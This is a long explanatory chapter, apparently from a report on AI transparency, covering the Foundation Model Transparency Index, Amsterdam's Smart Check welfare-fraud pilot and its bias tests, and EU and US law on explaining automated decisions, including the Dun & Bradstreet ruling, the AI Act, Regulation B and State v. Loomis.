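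Hospitals have been slow to act on this evidence. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### What AI developers tell the companies that build on their models

A hospital can test a sepsis model on the one task it performs. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose language model cannot test every use, so it depends more on what the developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public about their foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to their own purposes.

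The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four are about the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about its use. Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

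The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while Google scored 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. For a company choosing a model, some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer discloses | Developers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
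| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The last row matters because a model may have memorised the answers to questions it saw in training. A buyer who sees a high test score is then in the same position as a hospital reading Epic's fact sheet, because the number may be calculated correctly but still be a poor guide to how the product will perform. At least six developers also do not disclose how they number and retire versions, so their customers may be unable to tell which model they are using.

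The 2025 average is hard to compare with the averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 because the researchers rewrote the questions and made many of them stricter. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. The researchers also added companies that scored badly and had fewer reports written by the companies themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. These changes may explain some of the drop behind the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

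Six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but this is also partly because the questions were harder. Cases where a company stopped publishing specific information are better evidence of declining transparency. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not for its 2025 model.

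The totals have other weaknesses. Every question counts the same, so disclosing an organisation chart adds as many points as disclosing a risk test. A developer can also get a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the company that has it. That is honest, but the customer still doesn't have the answer. The index covers only public information, and customers may learn more under contract, as Epic's did.

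The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more transparency because they take on some of the model's risks. One of the ten companies that did not take part argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but that is hard to accept given the top three scores.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but disclose little about how they made the models. A customer can still run such a model on its own cases, which may protect the customer better than a long document would. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

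### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful with algorithms. The Dutch government had used one to look for childcare benefit fraud, and authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city's own earlier welfare tool had scored applicants partly by gender, neighbourhood and whether they had children.

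City staff began designing a replacement, Smart Check, in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and officials wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

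#### From score to investigation

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which has a readable curve for each input, so that staff and applicants could see which facts had produced a score. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

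Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, sets out what was to happen to an application:

1. The model gives it a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the cutoff as 0.56.
2. If the score is above the cutoff, an enforcement officer checks whether the application really needs investigation.
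3. If it does, a second officer investigates. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home.
4. An employee of the income department makes the final decision.

The model therefore could not refuse anyone. But investigations can delay money that people need to live on, and Lighthouse Reports describes them as stressful and sometimes traumatic.

The training data, drawn from 3,400 past investigations, had two problems. Caseworkers had judged subjectively what was "worth investigating", so the model could learn any prejudice they had. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants.

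#### The first bias tests

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Staff investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports compared several definitions for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
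| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures and Dutch people by the fourth. The measures conflict because the percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When such rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot produce equal results for both groups on all the measures.

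The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

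#### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among people who had not needed it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and outcome in the data, so inputs correlated with nationality became less useful for prediction.

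The change worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups grew on the fourth measure, the share of flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked, also grew.

The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed attention. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

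The model may have flagged too many applicants because it learned from data in which half the cases needed investigation. Such a model will overestimate the risk in a population where few cases do. If 7% of real applicants needed investigation and nothing else differed from the training data, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true chance of only about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff.

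The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. But the standard error of that 2.2-point gap is about 1.6 points, so the gap could easily be luck. The pilot was too small to establish whether the model was biased against women, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate.

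He wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

#### What openness achieved

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked Amsterdam for its code and documents. In earlier investigations the group had fought for more than a year to get such material. The city handed over the material at once, including several versions of the model.

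Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing applicants' records, which would normally have ended an audit. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, they instead wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The city sent back total counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic splits, before and after the reweighting. The journalists confirmed the city's main findings and discovered the bias against parents. However, they had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

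The city stopped the project because it had measured the bias itself and expected to answer for it. The journalists' audit did not cause the decision, since they published it a year and a half later, in June 2025. Groot Wassink told the council that other parties would "rightly" have criticized him for a biased pilot. Openness probably made the project harder to continue, but a city that kept its records closed could have run the same tests and reached the same decision.

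The city's openness did not persuade the people whom the model would assess. From autumn 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The members got the city to reduce the number of inputs and remove age, but they never accepted the plan. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the experiment. De Koning thought the group was too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree.

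They objected to the use of any model at all, so no explanation of a score could have satisfied them. The elected city council had even less say, because its members heard of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

#### The readable model and the open records

Smart Check had both a readable model and open records, which served different purposes. Because the model was readable, the journalists could invent an applicant and see how each fact about her changed the score. A real applicant could have learned the same about her own case.

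The evidence of bias came from counting wrongful flags in each group, which is also possible with a black box. None of the 15 curves was for nationality or gender, so reading them would probably not have revealed the bias. The curves might have helped afterwards, by showing which of them put one group at a disadvantage, but the city corrected the training data instead of editing a curve.

Records of outcomes mattered more for finding discrimination than a readable model did. Lighthouse Reports could have run nearly all of its tests on an opaque network if the records had been open. Outsiders would have found even a readable additive model as hard to audit as COMPAS if it had been kept secret.

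Open records also need to be kept up to date. The city last changed the register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, and it lists the system as out of use. But the entry still includes the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The pilot's results, which the entry omits, showed the opposite.

Since the pilot, caseworkers have gone back to screening applications, although the city's test found that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this hard to accept because the old process is also biased. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

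### How much single cases can prove

The first version of Epic's model, which did so badly in Michigan, seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. MetroHealth, a hospital system there, ran a randomized trial comparing emergency patients whose doctors could see the model's warning with patients who received usual care. With the warning, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Because patients were assigned at random, the warning is the most likely cause of these differences.

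The Michigan and Cleveland results are compatible. The Cleveland trial took place in an emergency department, and sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward. Pharmacists as well as doctors received the warnings there, so more people could act on them. A hospital that had read about only one of the results might have rejected a tool that could have helped its emergency patients, or installed it on every ward.

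The newer test at four health systems does not show whether the second version saves lives, because Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of its predictions but not patient outcomes. A more accurate warning helps only if staff respond to it, and they may not if three out of four flagged patients do not have sepsis.

Published cases are also unrepresentative. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that no one is required to report to a central body when faulty AI deprives a patient of proper care, so most failures probably never become public. Amsterdam opened its records when it was confident that its model was fair. Organisations with doubts have less reason to open theirs, so the systems outsiders can examine may be better than most.

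Smart Check is a counterexample to the claim that a readable model and open records guarantee fairness. It cannot show whether openness usually makes systems better, because there was no comparable case in which the same model was built in secret. The city could have answered a narrower question, whether the model wrongly flagged more people than caseworkers did, by randomly assigning half of the 1,600 applications to each.

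## What laws and courts require people to be told

Amsterdam opened its records by choice, and Epic's customers could see what their contracts allowed, but in some fields the law requires organisations to explain themselves. In Europe, affected people rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The leading case on it began with a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

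### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. When CK asked for this information, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, but refused to say more, saying the rest was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the phone company's refusal harder to understand.

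An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had broken the law. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the firm had done enough, even though the firm had supplied nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judges needed to know exactly what the firm had to hand over. Their expert recommended that it disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which the formula treats different data alike. The expert also recommended that the firm supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

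The Vienna judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that the firm must explain to CK, concisely and clearly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her tell which of her data the firm used, and the firm must provide it even if its model is complicated. The court reasoned that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions, which CK could not do without understanding the reasons for hers.

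For the same reason, a bank must do more than hand over its algorithm, even if its model is readable. The court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person who asked.

The court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, such as the bank's statement that it would have lent if debt had taken 35% of the applicant's income. But that statement mentions only debt, and the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how their data "have been used". A bank that gives only one counterfactual is therefore taking a legal risk.

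The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret. A firm that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. CK therefore has no automatic right to the firm's formula.

Under the ruling, CK can verify her own data, but she may have no way to find out whether the firm's account of its model is true, because the court did not adopt the expert's list. An authority or a judge would have to test the account for her, and would need technical help.

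### National courts since the ruling

In November 2025 a court in Wiesbaden applied the ruling to SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the plaintiff had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, but it gave the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank treated this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan.

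The court required a much more specific explanation than the judges in Luxembourg had described. SCHUFA must identify the kinds of data it used, rank them by their influence on the score, explain why they help to predict default, and describe how changes in the data would have altered the result. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the regional data protection authority to act but let it choose how, and SCHUFA could still appeal. The ruling came more than seven years after the bank refused the loan.

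German civil courts have disagreed about similar requests. One ordered a credit agency to explain how heavily each input counted, while others accepted the agency's claim of secrecy or found that no automated decision had taken place.

In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so an agency cannot escape its duties by pointing out that the lender made the final choice. But in June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, limited who can use the right to an explanation. A man had asked a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court sided with him because such companies may automatically refuse to let people with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The higher court overturned that judgment because nobody had established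 that the company had actually made such a decision about him.

Under this limit, someone who suspects he was refused a contract because of a score has to show that the score largely determined the refusal. He may be unable to, because the company that refused him probably knows more about that than he does.

In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced its basic score with one that consumers can calculate themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. PPC Land describes the new score as a points system with 12 criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

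Many consumers were still unhappy. vzbv (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose ratings had dropped from "excellent" to "good" or lower although their finances hadn't changed. One person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints don't show how common such cases are, but the reaction is understandable. People can use the published points to see how they got the new score, but not why it is lower than the old one, whose formula was secret, or why the new criteria are fair.

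### The EU AI Act's two audiences

The GDPR's right covers decisions that a computer makes more or less alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that only advise a human. It also distinguishes between the deployer of a system and the person affected by it.

Article 13 is for deployers. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, the input data it needs, and how staff should oversee it. In the triage example, the warning that the model ignores medicines would belong in these instructions. The hospital would receive the warning, but Article 13 does not require anyone to give it to the patient.

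*Article 86* lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could not avoid this duty by having a loan officer approve each refusal. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

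Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring, welfare decisions and emergency triage. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The table takes its dates from that law (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

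| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | The public | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Affected people | 2 August 2026 |
| Supply instructions (Article 13) for uses listed in Annex III | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
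| Supply instructions (Article 13) for AI in regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation took effect on schedule, but it may not help people much yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The text supports two readings: a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, and an applicant could reply that credit scoring is already on the list of high-risk uses.

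The delay also postpones two duties that would make the right usable. A bank that bought its model may not know enough to explain a refusal, and until December 2027 the developer has no duty under Article 13 to give it the information it needs. Deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to help decide about them has moved to the same date, so until then an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation.

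The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its developers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, including its rules on automated decisions. Kowalski (2026) wrote in *AI Act* in August that a European Parliament committee had yet to decide on the draft and that further negotiations were likely.

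### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the credit score it relied on, the main factors that lowered it, and a free copy of the report so that she can dispute mistakes.

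The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to pick the reasons. One is for the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. Suppose the bank does this with its additive model, where more points mean more risk. The averages are invented.

| Input | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
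| Late payments | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Share of income that goes to debt | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Yearly income | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Years in current job | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The bank would list late payments first and debt second. The commentary also allows the bank to compare her with all applicants, which might change the order of the reasons.

The notice can be very short. The commentary lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The bank would have to tell her that debt mattered, but not how much less debt would have been enough. In this respect, US law requires less than the Wiesbaden court did. But the duty also covers refusals by humans, and she doesn't have to prove that an algorithm made the decision.

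A neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to explain its decisions. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator, stated in a circular on complex algorithms that lenders may not use a model if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The circular added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

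In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue new guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. Lenders therefore have less reason to expect federal action over a doubtful SHAP explanation. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which circulars only interpret, and applicants can sue over it.

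### What US clinicians can find out about predictive tools

The US government wrote a transparency rule for clinical software, aimed at the people who use it. The health department's technology office certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to avoid losing Medicare payments. In December 2023, the office issued the rule, known as HTI-1, which made transparency about predictive tools a condition of certification from January 2025.

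If a developer supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified system, users must be able to look up 31 facts about it. They include:

- the tool's purpose, intended patients and intended users
- uses to avoid, and known risks and limitations
- how well the training data represent different groups of patients
- how accurate and fair the tool was in tests, including tests on outside data
- how the developer monitors and updates it.

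The hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model lacked much of this information. With it, a hospital could have seen whether anyone had tested the model on patients from elsewhere. But the rule lets developers state that some facts, including the results of outside tests, are unavailable. It also requires developers to disclose certain inputs, such as race, sex and age, but not all of them. A developer could therefore comply without mentioning that its sepsis model used antibiotics as an input.

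The rule covers only developers of certified record systems and the tools they supply, so a separate company that sold a triage model directly to the hospital would not have to provide the 31 facts. The rule also does not require anyone to give patients an explanation, disclose a model's formula, or use a readable model.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements, which it compared to "model cards", the short fact sheets that some developers publish with their models. The proposal, part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5, has no legal force until the office makes it final. Without the requirements, hospitals would have to negotiate for this information in their contracts or test the tools themselves. A large university hospital can do both, as the researchers in Michigan showed, but a small rural hospital may not be able to do either.

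### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

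Loomis appealed. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of people instead of him, and that the tool took account of his sex.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could have checked the inputs because the scores were based on his own answers and on public records. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including one that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

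Checking the inputs can expose clerical errors, but Loomis could not find out how much each input had counted toward his score. Nobody in the courtroom knew whether his age had contributed more than his criminal record. If it had, his lawyer could have argued that the score was a poor measure of his character. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how much to discount it.

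In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court itself had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She would have let the company file a brief, but her colleagues had refused to allow it.

If Rudin is right that COMPAS is simple enough to read, an expert could probably have explained the formula to the court in an afternoon, so complexity was not the obstacle. Under the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets, the company would have had to show the formula to a judge, who could have decided how much to reveal to the defence. That approach would have suited this case well, although the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing.

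### Whether any law requires a readable model

None of these laws requires an interpretable model. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that people can understand, the AI Act requires output that deployers can interpret, and US law requires lenders to state their main reasons. An organisation can try to meet each of these duties by using an opaque model and explaining it separately. The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest to banning opaque models, but only for lenders that cannot check their explanations.

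Legal scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the binding text promised only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The Court of Justice largely agreed with Selbst and Powles and called the right to an explanation "genuine".

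Rudin thinks such a right is too weak. She objected that the GDPR calls for an explanation instead of an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The words "actually applied" in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly resolve her objection, because an explanation that gives the wrong reasons does not describe what the firm did.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations cannot deliver the transparency the law aims at in disputes between parties with opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused. Explanation methods often disagree, so the bank can pick the method and settings that suit it.

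Wachter and her colleagues, by contrast, argued that counterfactual explanations would help applicants more than a description of the model's inner workings would. Bordt and colleagues' objection applies less strongly to counterfactuals, because an authority can check one by running the model once.

Some of the explanations that courts now ask for are harder to check when the model is opaque. The Wiesbaden court wants SCHUFA to rank the data by their influence on the score. With an additive model, the bank can read each factor's points from the model's curves, and a judge can check them once the bank states the baseline it used. With a neural network, the ranking can change with the explanation tool, and rerunning the model will not show which ranking is right. No law forbids opaque models, but they will become harder to defend as more courts demand such rankings.
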